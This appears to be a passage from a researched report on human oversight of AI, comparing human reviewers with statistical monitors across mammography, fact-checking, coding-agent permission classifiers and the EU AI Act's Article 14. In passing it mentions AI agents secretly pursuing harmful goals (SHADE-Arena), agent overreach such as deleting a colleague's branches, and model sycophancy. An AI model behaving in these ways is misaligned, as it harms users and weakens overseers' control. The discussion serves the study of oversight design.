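*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that deferring cases to human reviewers added little accuracy. The tasks included hard science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and deferral raised this to 69.3%. On the cases where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time.

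People were right and the model wrong in 8.9% of cases, so sending exactly those cases to a person could have added about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. But the model's confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers to identify those cases. People outscored the model on only one of the nine datasets, by one item out of 60. On SHADE-Arena, a test of noticing when an AI agent is secretly pursuing a harmful goal, people were right 42% of the time and the model 58%. The people were online workers, and specialists might have done better, especially on the science questions.

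### Mammograms that only the AI reads

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a plan for an AI to read some of them alone, and published the results in *Radiology* in August 2025. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, the study used 41,469 exams of 15,522 women, done in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The researchers set the plan's thresholds on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

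For each exam, the AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The chosen measure was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. If uncertainty was low, the probability alone determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

| | Radiologists read everything | AI decides when certain |
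|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty measure separated easy exams from hard ones. On the certain exams, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers and the radiologists found 88.9%. The case for letting the AI read these exams alone is that it saves a lot of work, about 15,800 readings in the test half, with a very small loss in detection. The first of the two radiologists also missed one cancer that the AI confidently passed as normal.

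The researchers applied the plan to old exams, so they could not observe how radiologists would read if they saw only the uncertain ones. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would differ in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam. The AI alone would have decided 19% of the recalls, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

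In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this method or to standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI method detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, with 44.2% less reading work and no significant increase in false positives. This is stronger evidence than a test on old exams. But the radiologists also had the AI's output to help them, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from using scores to assign one or two readers.

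### When a person and an AI judge the same case

Deferral gives each case to either the AI or a person. More often, a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly of this kind. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

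There were two exceptions. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, combinations did 0.19 better than the better of the two, though this could be chance. In decision tasks they did 0.27 worse. Combinations also did 0.46 better when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and 0.54 worse when the AI was more accurate. One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks:

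| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at recognising when to trust it. This counts against giving people the last word on a good monitor's scores. It is weaker evidence against deferral, because only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The average result in those three was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

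The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and used AI agents to find and read the studies. Of its 1,955 results from 420 papers, only 171 included a test of the AI alone. In those, people and AI together did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. Studies that divided the work between people and AI reported better results, but other differences between the studies could explain this.

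Most of the earlier experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten told participants the right answers. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations did 0.31 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, combinations did 0.30 better, though that figure is uncertain and no study had varied the feedback experimentally.

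Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a division of labour directly. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability for each. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people who saw it did worse than if they had simply followed it. The researchers then compared several arrangements with new participants:

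| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one, but the advantage may not last. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. A company that sends cases to people to improve accuracy should repeat the comparison whenever it changes its monitor.

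### What reviewers see before they judge

Showing people the probability helped by 3.4 points when they decided every case, but by only 0.2 points when they decided just the uncertain ones. This is expected, since a score near 50% carries little information.

Showing reviewers the monitor's verdict can also mislead them. Jain and colleagues gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI fact-checker's output on the 280 uncertain sentences. Without help, workers were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy to 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second increase could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

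These effects changed with practice. By a later round, the workers had become more accurate without help, and the search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The full output, with the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Reviewers of an agent's commands might similarly do best with facts they can check, such as who owns the files a command would delete. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

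Advice is most useful on the cases a reviewer knows least about. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this with a hiring game. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, and an algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, so participants needed no advice about them. Participants made better decisions with recommendations designed for the other applicants than with ones designed to be right as often as possible overall.

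### How many false alarms reviewers meet

If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, both stages of Claude Code's classifier together would send reviewers a queue of 483 cases, 83 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would send them nearly 8,600, about 93 of them dangerous. A reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous actions in the shorter queue stops about 75. To stop as many in the longer queue, the reviewer would have to catch 80% of the dangerous actions, which is unlikely given the research on vigilance, because only about one case in 92 would be dangerous.

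Even when a monitor gives reviewers a short queue of mostly real failures, they may approve many of them. In Yan's experiment, seven of the ten flagged actions were overreach, and people approved nearly half of those seven. On average, asking a person instead of blocking all ten actions let through about 3.2 cases of overreach and 2.7 necessary actions. Asking was therefore worthwhile only if blocking a necessary action did at least 1.2 times as much harm as allowing overreach. A company has to test the monitor and its reviewers together to find this out. *READY or Not* (2026) tests business agents this way, treating human review as part of the system.

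### Planted cases and unflagged cases

Airport X-ray systems sometimes insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. A company could likewise plant dangerous commands in its review queue, with a safeguard that stops them from running. This would show how many dangerous commands each reviewer misses and give the reviewer immediate feedback, which Berger and colleagues associate with better results. It might also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence for that is mainly the analogy to airport screening.

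The company would need quite a few planted cases, because a reviewer who catches 40 of 50 could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The cases should come from real past failures where possible, because reviewers could learn to recognise invented ones, as trained monitors do.

Planted cases measure reviewers' errors, but not the failures that the monitor never flags. In mammography, there can be many of these. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that only about 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, had received the AI's top score. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read the rest, although some may not have been visible at the time of screening.

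To find failures the monitor missed, people have to read some of the cases it passed. If they read 300 of these cases chosen at random and find no failures, the failure rate among passed cases is probably below 1%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' evaluations of AI answers to decide how many answers a company can release without review while limiting the error rate among those answers.

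This is much harder when failures are rare. In the example with 100 dangerous actions, the two-stage classifier passes about 99,500 actions, 17 of them dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 16% chance of containing at least one of the 17. The company could read more of the actions that scored just below the threshold, where missed failures are more likely, and adjust its estimate for the uneven sampling. But it should still read some of the actions with the lowest scores, because a new kind of failure may get a very low score.

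## What monitoring is for besides accuracy

Somebody has to be answerable when a decision turns out badly, and somebody has to decide what counts as a bad decision. People oversee AI partly for these reasons, which are missing from the fifth premise, that monitoring is for accuracy. Under that premise, a company could choose between people and programs by comparing their misses, false alarms and costs.

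In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons a regulator might want a person involved in an automated decision. Some concern performance, such as correcting mistakes or stopping the system in an emergency. Others include giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, having someone to hold liable, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. A regulator may want a person involved even if this makes the decisions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which role they want the person to fill, so nobody can tell whether the person is performing it well.

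### Catching errors, answering for them and defining them

A monitor that stops more unwanted branch deletions than a person does, without raising more false alarms, is better at catching errors. This doesn't mean the monitor can replace the person in other respects.

When an AI agent deletes a colleague's branches, someone has to explain why, repair the damage and accept the consequences. A classifier can record the reason for its decision, but nobody can fine or dismiss it. The company can answer for the classifier if someone there chose it, knew its miss rate and had the authority to change it. Accountability therefore requires a person, but that person doesn't have to approve each command.

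People also have to define failure before a monitor can look for it. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy, and making them more accurate would not have changed that. The choice of threshold depends on values too, because the worse a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold should be. People can use records of past outcomes to estimate how many failures each threshold would miss, but they have to judge for themselves how much a missed failure matters.

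TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a case in which people were involved but lacked this power. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades according to their schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A good student at a school with a poor record could reasonably object to this method even if the grades were accurate on average. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

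### What the EU's Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a separate article on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" systems such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. A coding agent that tidies up branches would not normally count as high-risk.

The official text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

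The left column of the table gives the main things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last row applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The right column considers whether someone could meet each requirement by supervising a statistical monitor instead of checking every output:

| Requirement | Someone who supervises a monitor |
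|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Possible, if they also see cases that the monitor passed |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automatic output | Possible, but they could over-rely on the monitor as well as on the AI |
| Interpret the output correctly | Possible, with suitable tools and training |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation | Possible, if they can act before irreversible harm occurs |
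| Stop the system safely | Possible |
| Have at least two people separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it | Not possible |

Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It requires that people be able to intervene, which is compatible with a monitor making most decisions. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on a European Commission forum, similarly argues that an organisation may be able to comply without people performing every oversight activity, and could use automatic supervisors to check that human oversight remains available and effective. This is not the Commission's own view, and the duty does not yet apply, so the limits of the duty are unsettled.

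But oversight has to be effective. Having a person supervise the monitor would be much easier to defend if that person also read a sample of the cases it passed, knew its measured miss rate and could change its threshold.

Having a person approve every output may not be effective either. TechDispatch defines effective oversight as involvement that tangibly improves outcomes. Many permission prompts would fail this test, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The briefing, which does not offer a legal interpretation, recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its advice.

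*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how a regulator could check compliance. A checklist is cheap and can confirm that the reviewer has taken a course and has a stop button. An empirical trial costs more, but it is the only way to show whether the reviewer notices when to press the button. One such trial would be to plant dangerous commands in a review queue.

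The rule requiring two people is the strictest part of the article, but its benefit depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the same resemblances fool them both, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Checking separately prevents copying, but it doesn't make similar faces easier to tell apart. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may deprive someone of their liberty.

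These duties will apply later than the EU first planned. The amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

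### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for an international agreement, which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

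Burnham was mainly concerned about AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. Burnham's statement does not specify how much control a person should have over a single command or medical scan. An accurate statistical monitor could even help people keep control by warning them sooner that something is going wrong. But Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future. That claim is about who has the right to set AI's aims, which better predictions cannot determine.

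### False assurance and misplaced blame

Requiring a person to be involved can do harm if the person cannot do the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff.

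A ban on solely automated decisions is particularly easy to get round, because an agency can have an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Requiring human discretion is not much safer. Green describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. The later study of bail judges suggests this safeguard can be weak, since most of those judges did worse than the score they were free to ignore.

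The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain was using an error-prone new navigation system in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations by accident. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

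Less dramatic cases follow the same pattern. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but TechDispatch reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. It would be unfair to hold these advisers answerable for the results, or a developer who approves a harmless-looking setup script when the prompt does not show the script's contents.

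Green proposes institutional oversight rather than leaving government decisions to algorithms. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This puts people in charge of the choices that determine most of the results, such as what the algorithm predicts and who can overrule it. An AI monitor would need more than one approval, because a model update can change the monitor's false-alarm rate overnight. Companies that sell coding agents also have no obvious equivalent of a democratic review.

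Crootof and colleagues agree that people in these roles often fail, but they blame much of this on careless design. They want regulators to specify a role and then give the person in it what the role requires. Call workers in Allegheny County show that this can succeed, as they had the information and time to correct many of their tool's errors. Green acknowledges the Allegheny County study but considers it an exception.

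In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto criticise Article 14 for presuming that overseers have almost superhuman abilities. They also question the belief that people are naturally the better safeguard. They suggest that human flaws are at least familiar, but that trusting people for that reason may preserve bad practices and rule out improvements that well-designed automation could bring.

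### What people lose when they defer

Recht worries about how mechanical rules affect the people who use them. Professionals who keep deferring to an app may lose their expertise. Entering too many decisions into computer systems tires them, and following rules is dull enough to make them complacent.

Research on over-reliance is easier to find than research on lost skill, and the two problems are easy to confuse. TechDispatch describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. This shows that bad advice misled them, but not that using AI had made them worse at reading mammograms without it. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test people without the AI before and after a long period of using it.

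The Allegheny studies are weak evidence against a rapid decline in skill, since newer workers made up for scores that were too low about as well as those who had learned the job without the tool. But people there still handled every call, and someone who sees only the cases a monitor refers gets much less practice.

Losing that practice may not matter much if people were approving prompts without reading them or learning what happened afterwards. It matters more for radiologists, who would have to go back to reading all the mammograms if the AI broke down. A hospital could have them read some complete sets of exams without the AI and compare their accuracy from year to year, though this would use up part of the time the AI saves.

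Recht's other concern is discretion. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that a score leaves out, and researchers don't count these benefits when they compare average accuracy. Whether removing their discretion is a loss depends on how they use it. If a bail judge releases a defendant to spare the family, the children will be grateful, but a childless defendant kept in jail with the same record might call it unfair.

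Green sees a permanent conflict in the work of judges, teachers and social workers, who are supposed to treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances. A fixed rule still requires a value judgment, which the person who writes the rule makes in advance for everybody.

### Rules that people can inspect

This can be an advantage, because people can read a written rule and argue about it. Burgess hoped that a parole score would be fairer and less political than the parole board. Almost a century later, anyone can see that the score counted nationality, and object to it. We can't tell from the prison psychiatrists' predictions whether they held similar prejudices. Recht notes that clinicians often cannot explain their judgments clearly, and the explanations people do give can be misleading. For instance, the analysts who worked with a coding agent mostly gave its arguments as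 their own reasons and seldom mentioned the agent.

Few AI monitors are as easy to read as Burgess's table. A permission classifier has written instructions, but nobody can tell from them how the model will apply them to a particular command. A probe with 3,584 weights has no instructions. An investigator can still test either by changing a single fact, such as who owns a file, and running the case again many times. That is harder with a human reviewer, who may remember the first version.

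People can challenge a decision only if they know about it. Green points out that people subject to automated decisions often aren't told about them and have no real chance to inspect or contest them. European data protection law lets people ask for human intervention after some automated decisions, but they have to know about this right and use it after the harm has occurred. A developer whose branch was deleted would need to find out that a classifier approved the deletion, what information the classifier had, and who can change its instructions.
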